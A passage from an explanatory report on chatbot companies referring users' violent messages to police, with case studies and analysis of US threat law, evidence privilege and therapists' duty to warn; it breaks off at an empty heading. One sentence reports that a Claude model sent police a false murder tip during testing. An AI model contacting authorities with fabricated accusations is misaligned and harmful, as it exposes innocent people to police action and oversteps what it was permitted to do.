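The Brazilian case is harder to judge. Küstür (2026), in *ChatGPT mesajları sonrası OpenAI FBI’ı devreye soktu*, relays a BBC News Brasil investigation. Over about two months, a 36-year-old farmer told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then die by suicide. He also wrote about schools, churches and the police. OpenAI judged the threat serious and imminent and reported it to the FBI. The case then passed through a cybercrime unit in Brazil's Ministry of Justice to the state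 police.

Police arrested him on 19 June, a day before the date by which he allegedly planned to kill his son. At his home they found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope. The head of the state's cybercrime police said what officers found matched the information from OpenAI. But police think the rope may have been connected with suicidal thoughts, and they sent the substances for testing. The man denies that he planned to harm his son.

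In one message, he wrote that he had offered someone $50,000 to kill him and his son, and that the person had refused because a child was involved. Investigators could check this claim against his phone, which they were still examining in September. If they find that conversation, he had already tried to arrange a murder, but if no such person exists, he may have invented other parts of the plan too.

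Both men also talked of killing themselves, and OpenAI still handled the conversations as threats to others.

### Three cases with little but words

The Bonita Springs case began at 5:10 a.m. on Saturday, 26 September, when a 30-year-old woman told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office right away. Almost 20 hours later, she wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, gives the wording and times from the arrest report.

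The two messages are mixed evidence of how dangerous she was. She had not carried out the attack that the first described as immediate by the time she wrote the second, but a new gun is a serious warning sign. Anthropic's reviewers decided the threat was credible, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026). TechSpot doesn't mention whether deputies found the gun, which would be the most useful fact for judging that decision.

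Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and the county sheriff said she had told them that she used AI like a "diary". This is believable, since many people use chatbots that way, but people can also record real plans in a diary, so it doesn't settle whether she meant what she wrote. The deputies who assessed her explanation worked for the office she had threatened, so they had good reason to be careful but were not neutral.

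Prosecutors filed a felony charge on 30 September. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reports that the court appointed a public defender and set the arraignment, the hearing where a defendant enters a plea, for 2 November. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counts this conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach the police since August.

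In the earlier San Francisco case, a user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* cites local reporting of the police report, which says Anthropic told officers that the man intended to kill company employees. That statement treats his expressed intent as a plan, and officers who receive such a report may arrive expecting a killer.

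The man later told the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, but someone planning an attack might say the same, so his denial proves little. Days after his messages, security guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. No published report links the two events, but the second helps explain why the company would not want to dismiss threats against its staff.

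The South Korean case looks most like a company taking a threat too seriously. On 24 November, a man in his 40s became frustrated with Claude's answers and threatened to blow up Anthropic's California headquarters. *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic immediately told the FBI, which asked the South Korean police for help. Officers traced his IP address and searched his flat on 2 December. They found no explosives, and he told them he had just been swearing at the AI as a joke.

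The police decided that he posed no danger and ended the investigation on the spot. They were still considering whether he could face charges, but a day later New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the case was closed. The police said the threat was apparently made in jest.

Anthropic's staff didn't know the result of the search when they reported him, but they could presumably see his frustration with Claude in the same conversation. They could probably also tell that he was in South Korea, roughly 9,000 kilometres from the building. He might have had help in California, but neither news report mentions any sign of it. On the published facts, he was an angry customer venting at a product, and the danger was not imminent.

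In this case and the San Francisco one, Anthropic was judging a threat against itself. Its staff may take such threats more seriously than threats against strangers, which would be understandable but could lead them to over-read more often. Comparing how often the company refers users to the police for each kind of threat would help show whether this happens.

### How fast did the reports travel?

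Anthropic took four days to report the San Francisco user. In the South Korean case it acted immediately, but police took eight days to reach the man's door. In the West Palm Beach case, local detectives had the chats for about six days before the arrest. Nobody has published when OpenAI contacted the FBI about either of its cases, so we can't tell how long its reviewers took.

Eight days is far too slow for a real bomb threat. If staff at Anthropic believed the man was about to attack, warning the building's security team would have protected people sooner than a search on the other side of the Pacific. The Brazilian file also passed through several agencies, and if the alleged deadline was real, police had only a day to spare. A company with users around the world will often have to report them through several agencies like this, unless it has direct contacts with police in each country.

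A faster process leaves less time to catch mistakes. The Florida detectives had six days to look at the texts before they made an arrest, but someone could have died in that time if the man had acted. One sensible approach would be for police to contact the likely victim at once while they continue checking the evidence. They can't do that when the user never identifies anyone, as is the case with many violent messages.

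In all five cases the company decided to make the report. Chatbots can also contact the police by mistake. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that a Claude model sent police a false tip during testing. This was not a referral, but police might still have to investigate such a tip.

### What a report can cost a harmless person

A wrongly suspected user can suffer much of the harm before anyone has established what they meant. The West Palm Beach man spent two days in jail, had to post $100,000 bail and lost his job in June, about two months before his plea. He had been harassing someone, but an employer could dismiss a user who had only been venting just as quickly, and might not take them back if prosecutors later dropped the case.

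Bail can be expensive even for someone a court later clears. In Florida, a defendant who can't raise the full amount normally pays a bail bond company a nonrefundable fee of about 10%. On bail of $100,000, that would be $10,000, before legal fees.

Publicity about an arrest may last longer than the case. News sites published the Bonita Springs woman's name within about a week of her arrest, when she had only been accused. An employer who searches for her name years from now may find the charge more easily than the outcome. The BBC withheld the Brazilian man's name, but it did so to protect the child.

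People in a mental health crisis also risk being detained, because police in many places can take a person for a psychiatric assessment without their consent. In Florida, officers can do this without charging the person with a crime, and the facility can hold them for up to 72 hours. This may save the life of someone who is suicidal. But if a new mother has intrusive thoughts of harming her baby and a reviewer misreads her fear as a plan, she could spend several nights away from the baby and become convinced that she really is dangerous.

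The police visit can itself be dangerous. South Korean media reported that a tactical unit went to the man's home in case of an emergency. Moon says the unit was on standby and calls the event a visit, while New Vision calls it a raid, so it is hard to know how frightening it was. Officers who expect explosives or a new gun are likely to arrive armed and tense, and the user does not know why they have come.

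In December 2017, a police officer in Wichita, Kansas, shot dead an unarmed man at his front door after a hoax caller reported a killing and hostages at the address. A company's referral is very different from a hoax because the user did write the messages, but officers at the door still depend on someone else's description of the danger. None of the reports on the five chatbot cases mentions an injury during the police response. That is reassuring, but five cases are too few to show that such visits are safe.

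In 2022, The New York Times described how Google had reported an innocent San Francisco father over photographs of his toddler that he had taken for a doctor. Police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account, and he lost years of emails, contacts and family photos. A user wrongly reported over a violent message could also lose their account and everything they had confided to the chatbot.

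Calling the police may also harm people the company never reports, if they hear about these cases and stop confiding in chatbots when they need help.

### What do an arrest or a quiet ending prove?

An arrest means police believed they had enough evidence of a crime. In Florida that crime can be the written threat itself, so officers don't need to show that the writer was about to carry it out. The Bonita Springs woman faces up to 15 years in prison over two messages, even if she would never have gone near the sheriff's office. Courts decide whether such messages meet the legal definition of a threat.

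The West Palm Beach man faced three charges, for stalking, written threats to kill or injure, and using a communications device to commit a felony, with a combined maximum sentence of 25 years. He pleaded guilty to all three on 13 August. The judge withheld adjudication, which means he accepted the plea without entering a formal conviction, and imposed eight years' probation. The man must wear an ankle monitor for the first two years and may not contact the woman or have a gun. He must also complete a domestic violence course and undergo a mental health assessment.

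Even a man who had never meant to kill anyone would have had good reason to accept the deal, which offered probation when he faced up to 25 years in prison. None of the charges was attempted murder, and Colton (2026) accurately calls it a stalking case in the headline, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*. The defendant's former girlfriend had reason to be afraid of him whether or not he would have killed her, and the court has ordered him to leave her alone. OpenAI's report probably did some good even if it didn't prevent a murder.

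The lack of an arrest is just as hard to interpret. Police may have decided that the user was harmless, or they may have been worried but lacked the evidence for a charge. A visit could also persuade someone to abandon a real plan before officers find any evidence of it. The report would then have prevented violence, but the police record would look much like the record of a user who was joking.

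An example with invented numbers shows how often this could happen. Suppose companies report 1,000 users and police visit them all. Without the visits, 20 of these users would have attacked somebody. The visits stop half of those attacks.

| After the police visit | Would have attacked without it | Would never have attacked |
|---|---|---|
| The user attacks somebody | 10 | 0 |
| The user attacks nobody | 10 | 980 |

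Outsiders see 990 cases in which no attack followed the report. In ten of them, or about 1%, the report prevented an attack, but nobody can tell which ten. A company could describe any of the 990 as a tragedy it had averted, and a critic could say the police had harassed an innocent person, but both would usually be guessing. The ten attacks that happened anyway would be the easiest to identify, and they would make the system look useless even though it had stopped half of the attacks.

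In this example, police visit 98 harmless people for each attack they prevent. Many people would accept that if the attack would have killed someone and each visit was a polite conversation at the door, but far fewer would if each of the 98 spent two nights in jail and lost a job. A company can therefore be right to report a user who turns out to be harmless, and the case for reporting is stronger when the police response does less damage.

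Hindsight can also have the opposite effect from the one in the LaBines' experiment, because people who know that nothing happened may find a reasonable report absurd.

Better evidence would have to come from comparing groups of users. Before OpenAI loosened its criteria, it banned some people whom it would now refer to the police. The Tumbler Ridge attacker was one, but there were presumably others who never hurt anybody. If researchers could match those bans with later police records, they could estimate how often such users become violent when no officer visits them. They could then compare that rate with the rate among similar users whom the company refers today.

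This test would be imperfect because a ban might change what someone does, police records miss a lot of violence at home, and serious attacks are so rare that the researchers would need many accounts. OpenAI has published no such comparison.

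## Is a threat typed to a chatbot a crime?

A threat typed to a chatbot is probably not a crime in most of the United States if the writer believed no person would read it. But company staff can read chats, and Florida has an unusually broad statute that prosecutors are now using against a Claude user. No court is known to have decided whether a threat typed only to a chatbot is a crime. Prosecutors can also use a message that breaks no law as evidence to help convict its writer of a different offense.

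### What counts as a true threat

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much violent talk but not true threats, a category the Supreme Court has defined over more than fifty years.

In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a young man who had told an anti-war rally that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The crowd had laughed, and the Court saw the remark as crude political exaggeration. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *What constitutes a true threat?* uses the case as an example of speech that sounds threatening but is protected.

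*Virginia v. Black* (2003), a case about burning crosses, supplied the definition of a threat that courts still use. The speaker must mean to tell others that he seriously intends "to commit an act of unlawful violence" against a particular person or group, but he need not plan to carry it out. The Court said states may ban such threats because they cause fear, the fear disrupts people's lives, and the violence might happen. Four justices objected to a rule that let jurors infer an intent to intimidate from the burning cross alone.

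Courts also had to decide what a speaker has to know. *Elonis v. U.S.* (2015) concerned a man whose wife had left him and who posted violent lyrics on Facebook about her, his co-workers and a kindergarten class. He told another user, "My writing is therapeutic." The trial judge told jurors to convict if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would see a threat. The Supreme Court held that this standard was too low because the federal threats statute required more than carelessness. Jurors could convict him if he wanted to threaten somebody or knew that readers would take his posts as threats. An appeals court later still upheld his convictions because it was satisfied that the jury would have convicted him under the correct instruction.

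*Elonis* interpreted a statute, so it left open what mental state the Constitution requires for a threat conviction. The Court settled that question by seven votes to two in June 2023, in a case about a man who had sent hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages to a musician. According to SCOTUSblog's *Counterman v. Colorado*, the state must prove that the speaker had some understanding of how threatening his words were, and recklessness is enough. A reckless speaker is aware of a substantial risk that others will take his words as a threat of violence, and goes ahead anyway.

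Some lawyers feared that *Counterman* would let stalkers go free by claiming they hadn't understood their effect on people. Birnholtz and Kugler (2026), in *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech*, found that this has mostly not happened. No federal conviction has been overturned because of *Counterman*, although some state courts have vacated convictions where the jury received the wrong instructions.

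### When the only addressee is a machine

Suppose a man types "I'm going to kill my brother-in-law" to Claude and tells nobody else. The federal statute at issue in *Elonis* covers anyone who transmits a communication containing a threat to injure another person. His message travels to Anthropic's servers, so he has transmitted something, but it is less clear that he has communicated with anyone.

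A prosecutor's better argument is that the man communicated with Anthropic's staff rather than the chatbot, which isn't a person and can't be frightened. A threat doesn't have to reach its target, and a reviewer who believes the message may well be afraid for the brother-in-law. But the man didn't choose this reader, and the reviewer sees the message only if software flags it.

The three reasons in *Black* also fit this case badly. The brother-in-law feels no fear until somebody tells him, and any disruption begins when the company calls the police. The remaining reason, the chance that the man means it, is a good reason to investigate him but a weaker one for punishing the sentence itself.

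The prosecution would also have to prove the man's state of mind. The table shows how the usual legal levels of mental state apply to a threat that a company reviewer reads.

| What the writer had in mind | Legal term | Enough under *Counterman*? |
|---|---|---|
| He wanted staff to read it and be afraid | Purpose | Yes |
| He was practically certain that staff would read it as a threat | Knowledge | Yes |
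| He was aware of a substantial risk of this and typed it anyway | Recklessness | Yes |
| He never thought about it, though a careful person would have | Negligence | No |

*Counterman* doesn't settle whether a speaker must be aware that anyone is listening, because the musician plainly received the messages sent to her. A defence lawyer would argue that this awareness is required. It makes little sense to say that someone ignored the risk of frightening a reader if he thought there was no reader.

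Many users would fall into the last row, since DuckDuckGo's survey found that many people don't know how companies handle chats. The terms of service may mention human review, but a person who never opened them was careless at most. The evidence would be stronger against someone whose account the company had already banned for violent messages, or who had discussed the recent arrests with the chatbot. An on-screen warning that staff may read violent messages would be fairer to users, but it would also make those who kept typing them easier to convict.

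Even a well-informed user might doubt that the risk was substantial, since staff read only a tiny share of what hundreds of millions of people type. The prosecution could answer that companies search specifically for violent messages, so the relevant figure is the chance that a person reads a message like this one.

The law applies more easily to threats against the chatbot company. A user who tells Claude that he will blow up Anthropic's headquarters may well want Anthropic to see the message. He could therefore be easier to convict than someone who treats the chatbot as a diary and writes about harming a neighbour, even if she is more dangerous.

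Fiction makes the question harder. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, describes a federal prosecution over violent statements in the online game Roblox. The government argued that there was no "avatar" exception for threats made in character. The court disagreed and dismissed the indictment, because the case depended on whether the other players would have taken the defendant seriously, and they were in character too. A chat with Claude has no other players, so the equivalent question would be how the story looked to a reviewer who started reading at the flagged passage, which is a much harder test for the writer to pass.

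### Florida's "viewed by another person"

Florida's law is broader than most. Section 836.10 of the Florida Statutes, *Written or electronic threats to kill, do bodily injury* (2024), makes it a felony to "send, post, or transmit" a writing or electronic record threatening to kill or physically harm another person, or threatening a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. The offense covers threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". The text doesn't require that anyone view the threat or that the target learn of it.

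The law used to be much narrower. The Florida Statutes' *Written threats to kill or do bodily injury* (2015) applied to a person who both wrote and sent a threat. *Written Threat to Kill or Do Bodily Injury*, a guide by a Tampa law firm, quotes older wording that required the recipient to be the person threatened. In 2016 a Florida appeals court threw out a case against a teenager who had threatened a school on Twitter, because he had not sent the tweets to the people he threatened. The legislature amended the law in 2018 and 2021.

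The statute's plain wording gives the Bonita Springs prosecution a good starting point. The woman typed her messages into a service that sent them to a company, where reviewers could open them and did. In the post *She used Claude as a diary*, software blogger slabb (2026) argues that a review policy nobody reads turned private writing into something a prosecutor could use, but accepts that the statute's reach is unsettled.

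The defence has several replies. If "may be viewed" covers anything an employee could open, it also covers a note backed up to cloud storage and an unsent email draft. Legislators who wanted to reach public posts are unlikely to have meant that. The statute also exempts internet companies from liability for carrying or storing "messages of others", which suggests that its drafters saw the company as the carrier of a threat, not its audience. Under Florida law, courts must also read an ambiguous criminal statute in the way most favourable to the accused.

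Section 836.10 doesn't mention the writer's state of mind either. In a case before Florida's Third District Court of Appeal (2020), the defendant, N.D., argued that an earlier version therefore failed to separate people who were "merely venting anger" from those making real threats. Three years later, *Counterman* partly filled this gap by requiring states, including Florida, to prove that the writer was at least reckless about how threatening the words were.

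The defence probably has the better argument if a user sincerely thought only a machine would see the message, but a jury may not believe she did. Jurors will know that she wrote about a new gun, and her explanation that Claude was her diary came after the arrest.

The guilty plea in West Palm Beach doesn't settle whether a threat typed to a chatbot is a crime. The charges rested on the man's messages to his former girlfriend as well as those to ChatGPT, according to the Washington Post article *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026). Because she had received his messages and was frightened, prosecutors didn't need to treat the chatbot, or OpenAI's staff, as an audience. And because he pleaded guilty, no judge had to rule on the point.

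### Diaries, private messages and therapists

In past cases about violent words in private settings, courts have generally asked whether the writer chose to share them. In *Doe v. Pulaski County Special School District* (2002), a boy had written a letter at home about raping and murdering a former girlfriend. The boy let a friend who found the letter read it, and also discussed it with the girl. The appeals court allowed the school to expel him, but held that the state may punish a threat only if the writer knowingly or intentionally communicated it to someone.

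Two years later, another federal appeals court considered a teenager's drawing of an attack on his school. He had kept it in a cupboard at home for two years before his younger brother accidentally took the sketchpad to school. The court held that the drawing was protected because he had never meant to share it. These were school discipline cases, so they don't bind a Florida criminal court, but their reasoning would help someone who honestly regarded Claude as a notebook.

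A chat is closer to a private message than to a drawing in a cupboard, because the writer sends it to a company. Even private messages about violence aren't always threats. In 1997 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering Michigan and three other states, upheld the dismissal of charges over emails in which a student and another man had swapped fantasies of violence against women. It did so because the men had not sent the emails to intimidate anyone. The comparison with a chatbot is fairly close, since someone who indulges a revenge fantasy with ChatGPT isn't trying to intimidate it into doing anything, but not all courts require that purpose.

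A threat told to a therapist does reach another person, and prosecutors have brought charges over such threats. The usual obstacle is evidence, because federal courts have recognised since 1996 a privilege that keeps confidential conversations with a psychotherapist out of court. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit applied it to a postal worker who had told his therapists that he wanted to kill his supervisor. The therapists could warn the supervisor, but they couldn't testify against their patient. Prosecutors had no case without that testimony, so the court upheld the dismissal of the charge.

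The result was different in 2008 for a man who told his therapist that he would attack the people handling his compensation claim. He knew the therapist would pass the threat on to them. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the statement had never been confidential, so the privilege didn't apply. A prosecutor could use the same reasoning against a chatbot user who knew that the company reported threats, but it would be much weaker against one who didn't, since the court relied on what the man actually knew.

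A user who vents to Claude may have a better argument than a patient would that she threatened nobody. But if a court rejects that argument, her position is weaker than a patient's, because she has no privilege to keep her words from the jury.

### The same message in England

Under an English act of 1861, a threat to kill is a crime only if a person makes it "to another" and intends the other to fear that it will be carried out. Someone who thinks he is alone with a machine does not have that intent.

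The Online Safety Act 2023 created a broader offence of sending a message that threatens death or serious harm. The sender must intend that an individual who encounters the message will fear that the threat will be carried out, or be reckless as to whether they will. A reviewer at Anthropic could be that individual, but a prosecutor would have to prove what the sender thought about a human reader's reaction. Under Florida's text, a prosecutor could argue that it is enough that somebody could have read the message. The English offence seems better suited to chatbots, because it covers the user who hopes to frighten a reviewer.

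### When the chat is evidence of something else

Prosecutors can often bring charges even if the message itself isn't a crime. The First Amendment limits what speech they can punish, but it doesn't stop them from using a person's words to prove what he intended or did. The table shows how a violent chat could support different charges.

| Charge | What the chat contributes | What else prosecutors must prove |
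|---|---|---|
| Making a threat | The message is the crime itself | That the writer communicated it, with at least recklessness |
| Attempted murder | Evidence of intent | A substantial step towards the killing |
| Stalking | Evidence of motive, or of what the stalker knew | Repeated conduct aimed at the victim |
| Conspiracy | Evidence of the plan | An agreement with another person |

Planning alone is usually not a crime. If a man asks ChatGPT how long his brother-in-law takes to walk home, he has not yet attempted a crime. If he then waits on the route with a gun, his question is strong evidence of why he is there. The chatbot can't be his co-conspirator, because a conspiracy needs at least two people.

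*Counterman* may have made private chats more useful to prosecutors, because they now have to show what a speaker understood. Birnholtz and Kugler found that courts have cited the decision to justify admitting damaging evidence of a defendant's intent. Suppose the man texts his brother-in-law "watch your back" and later says it was a joke. A message to Claude that evening, saying he hopes the text keeps his brother-in-law awake, would be strong evidence that he wasn't joking.

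Prosecutors in the Roblox case also wanted to use words the defendant had typed without an audience. His worried uncle had installed a program that recorded his keystrokes. It captured him writing that he wanted to attack the police in Austin, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The recording might show what he was thinking, but not how the other players understood what he said in the game.

Text from a chatbot can become part of a crime, such as harassment, if the user sends it to other people. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her, then sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

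Waldvogel and De Vynck found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years. This is certainly an undercount, because police and civil litigants don't have to present everything they collect. Most of the cases they describe don't involve threats. In Missouri, a student damaged 17 cars in a campus car park one night and asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty. A confession like this is better evidence than a statement such as "I could kill him", because police can check it against the damaged cars.

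### How police get the chats

Under the Fourth Amendment, police generally need a warrant to search a phone unless its owner consents. The Missouri student let officers search his phone. Michael Price, a lawyer who specialises in such searches, told the Post that most people consent, although he thinks they shouldn't.

The Fourth Amendment's protection of the company's copy is less certain. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers, people generally have no constitutional expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. If courts applied the doctrine strictly, the Constitution would not require police to get a warrant for a user's confessions held by OpenAI.

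Courts have since limited the doctrine. The Sixth Circuit held in 2010 that police need a warrant for the contents of emails, even though the provider could read them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required one for a long record of a phone's location. A year of chats reveals more about a person than either, so courts will probably require a warrant for chats too. The government's best counterargument is that an email provider only delivers messages to other people, while a chatbot company processes them itself and sometimes has staff read them.

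A federal ruling in New York in February 2026 gives that argument some support. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, had asked Claude about defence strategies. Prosecutors found the chats on devices seized under a warrant, and Heppner claimed lawyer-client privilege. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim because Claude is not a lawyer. Blockworks' *Your chatbot keeps receipts* reports that Rakoff also found Heppner had no "reasonable expectation of confidentiality" in chats that Anthropic recorded.

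This reasoning doesn't carry straight over to a threats case. A user may sincerely expect confidentiality even if that expectation is unreasonable. That would make her negligent about who could read her words, and since *Counterman*, negligence is not enough for a conviction. The ruling also concerned legal privilege, so it didn't decide whether police need a warrant to get chats from a company.

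These limits don't apply in the usual way when the company goes to the police first. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a company that scans its own service for its own reasons is a private party. In a 1984 case, delivery workers had found drugs in a damaged parcel, and the Supreme Court allowed officers to look again at what the workers had already seen. By the same logic, police can probably read the passages a company reviewer has read but would need a warrant for the rest of the account.

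### Should chats with an AI be privileged?

Sam Altman wants the law to treat conversations with an AI more like those with a doctor or lawyer. He wrote in 2025 that "the same level of protection needs to apply to conversations with AI", because people increasingly bring it sensitive questions and private worries. This argument is strongest for people who confide in a chatbot because they can't afford a therapist. The violent fantasies they type can be used as evidence, even when the same words said to a therapist could be kept out of court.

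Laura Abelson, a law professor who specialises in evidence, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that any court was "very unlikely" to create such a privilege while the field is unregulated. Legislators could, but they would have to decide what it covers. The privilege for therapy depends on a trained professional and a conversation meant as treatment. Someone might discuss a tax return, a bereavement and a grudge with a general chatbot in the same hour, and a rule that protected all three would also hide evidence of tax fraud.

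Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, points out that therapists have duties as well as privileges. If they know a patient will hurt someone, they have to warn that person. In Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), he wonders whether the same duty should apply when people use a chatbot in place of a therapist. Under Altman's comparison, OpenAI would then have new obligations as well as the protection.

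OpenAI also has its own interest in a privilege, because it faces dozens of lawsuits in which chat logs are central evidence, and a broad privilege could make them harder for opponents to obtain. How much harder would depend on who controlled the privilege. With doctors and lawyers it belongs to the patient or client, so a user, or the family of one who had died, could still choose to release the chats. Altman's proposal also fits poorly with his company's practices, because any privilege is based on confidentiality and OpenAI has contractors read users' conversations to improve its model.

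A narrower rule could follow the Sixth Circuit's approach to therapists. A company could warn a potential victim or the police, but prosecutors couldn't use a person's emotional disclosures to a chatbot as evidence against them at trial. Police could still check on someone who sounded dangerous. The rule would prevent some convictions, including those of a few people who meant what they wrote. Prosecutors in the West Palm Beach case would still have had the texts the man sent to his former girlfriend, but those in the Bonita Springs case would have had almost no evidence, based on what has been reported so far.

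## Must a company warn anyone about a dangerous user?

US federal law lets a chatbot company tell the authorities about a user who may hurt someone, but doesn't require it to. A company that stays silent might still be liable for negligence, a question the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits have brought before a federal court in San Francisco. The nearest precedent, a 1976 California ruling about a therapist, only partly fits a chatbot company. The European Union requires some online services to report threats to life, but it is unclear whether the requirement covers chatbots.

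### What the law permits

The Stored Communications Act, a US statute from 1986, generally forbids companies to disclose the contents of messages they store or process for the public. An exception, as published by the legal site FindLaw, lets a company give messages to "a governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A matching exception covers account records, such as names and addresses. OpenAI's emergency policy follows this wording closely.

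A company that reports a user who turns out to be harmless hasn't broken this law if it sincerely believed there was an emergency. But the danger has to be urgent, and a user's vague plan for next summer is hard to describe as an emergency. This requirement may be one reason OpenAI kept the word "imminent" when it loosened its other criteria.

The exception doesn't let a company send a user's threatening messages to the person threatened, because a private individual isn't a governmental entity. It doesn't seem to cover foreign police either, because the definition of that term in OpenJurist's *18 USC 2711* includes only agencies of the United States, its states and their subdivisions. Read literally, the exception would have let OpenAI send the Tumbler Ridge messages to the FBI but not directly to the RCMP, though the FBI could have passed them on. The Brazilian and South Korean reports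 both went through the FBI. A company can also disclose messages with the user's consent, and might argue that its terms of service provide that consent.

The Act may not apply to chatbots. It protects messages that a company processes for a customer only if the company has no authority to read them for other purposes, and OpenAI uses many chats to train its models. According to The Canadian Press, Judge Corley found in the Tumbler Ridge cases that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding whether to unseal court documents, so her finding doesn't settle whether the Act applies to emergency reports. If the Act doesn't apply, OpenAI is freer to warn a victim directly than it would be under the exception.

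Canada's federal privacy act for businesses lets a company tell a wider range of people. The version published by the Government of Canada (2004) allows disclosure without consent to anyone who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security, which could include the intended victim. But the company must then inform the user in writing without delay, so a dangerous user would learn that the company had reported him.

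The EU's Digital Services Act goes further. Article 18, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. If a hosting service learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly tell the police or the courts. Suspecting that such a crime is likely is enough, and the article doesn't mention an emergency.

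ChatGPT stores its users' conversations, which is an argument for treating it as a hosting service, but unlike an ordinary web host, it also writes half of each conversation. Even for services that Article 18 clearly covers, the duty is vague. The European Commission consulted on it for seven weeks from November 2025, according to its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026). In the questionnaire, available as BSA's *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA*, the Commission accepted that the article leaves open which crimes count and what information a company must hand over.

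| Law | Permission or duty | Whom the company may or must tell | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | Permission | US federal, state or local authorities | It believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury |
| Canadian privacy act | Permission | Anyone who needs the information | An emergency threatens life, health or security |
| EU Digital Services Act | Duty | Police or judicial authorities | It suspects a crime that threatens life or safety |

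The American statute also requires an annual report that could provide evidence on over-reading. The attorney general must tell Congress how many accounts companies have disclosed to the Justice Department under the emergency exception, and must summarise the reasons for disclosure in cases that the department closed without criminal charges. The FBI is part of the department, so if the Act covers chatbots, the reports should include some of OpenAI's referrals.

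### The therapist's duty

In August 1969, a patient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two psychiatrists decided that he should be committed for observation. Campus police detained him at Moore's request, found him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered that Moore's notes be destroyed and that nobody try again to detain the patient. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October the patient killed her at her home.

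Her parents alleged these facts in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1976. They had to overcome the common-law rule that people normally have no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those it endangers. For example, a passenger who overhears a threat on a bus and says nothing isn't liable for what follows.

The exception applies to someone who has a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim. The court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient is enough, even if the therapist has never met the person in danger. It drew on older cases in which courts held doctors liable for carelessly failing to diagnose a contagious disease that the patient then passed to others.

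The resulting duty applies when a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. The therapist must then use reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim, which may mean warning the victim, warning someone likely to tell the victim, or calling the police. Moore had called the police, but the parents could still sue because nobody had warned their daughter.

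Psychiatrists' organisations objected that their members' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The court answered that a therapist needs only the ordinary skill of the profession, and that a mistake visible in hindsight doesn't prove negligence. It called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the outcome only because these therapists had predicted the killing. He rejected the "should have concluded" part of the rule because he doubted that there was any professional standard for predicting violence.

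The court let the parents pursue their claim but didn't decide whether the therapists had been negligent, and the case later settled.

States have since adopted different rules. California put the duty into a statute in 1985, and since 2013 therapists there can meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect and 17 that only permit it. The remaining four have no such rule. Courts also disagree about who counts as a victim. Some ask only whether the harm was foreseeable, while others require a closer connection between the threat and a particular person. In 1980 California's Supreme Court refused to hold a county liable after a teenager it had released killed a child in his neighbourhood. He had threatened to do so before his release, but had not said which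 child.

### Should AI companies have the same duty?

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argued on the legal site Lawfare in April 2026, two months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, that courts should extend the duty to AI companies. She thinks the principle behind *Tarasoff* is adaptable because it protects people from a danger that one party knows about and has some responsibility for. She considers the OpenAI case relatively straightforward, since software had flagged the account and people had read the messages.

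Her second example is *Gavalas v. Google*. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the man's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but the company never restricted or suspended it. He had uploaded pictures of knives and a tearful video in which he told Gemini he loved it. Lior suggests Google could have limited his access or alerted the authorities. She also raises the idea of asking adult users to name an emergency contact, because when the danger is suicide there is no separate victim to warn.

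She would begin with a duty limited to conversations that a company's software already flags as dangerous. This would at least give companies a clearer idea of what the law requires.

Lior's least convincing argument is that the duty would be easier to justify for chatbots than for therapists, since software companies owe their users less confidentiality than therapists owe their patients. Someone who types a violent thought into a chatbot may care as much about privacy as a patient does, and the law's failure to protect that privacy isn't a reason to value it less. A therapist can also explain the limits of confidentiality before a patient starts talking, while many chatbot users don't know that anyone reads their chats.

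### How far does the comparison go?

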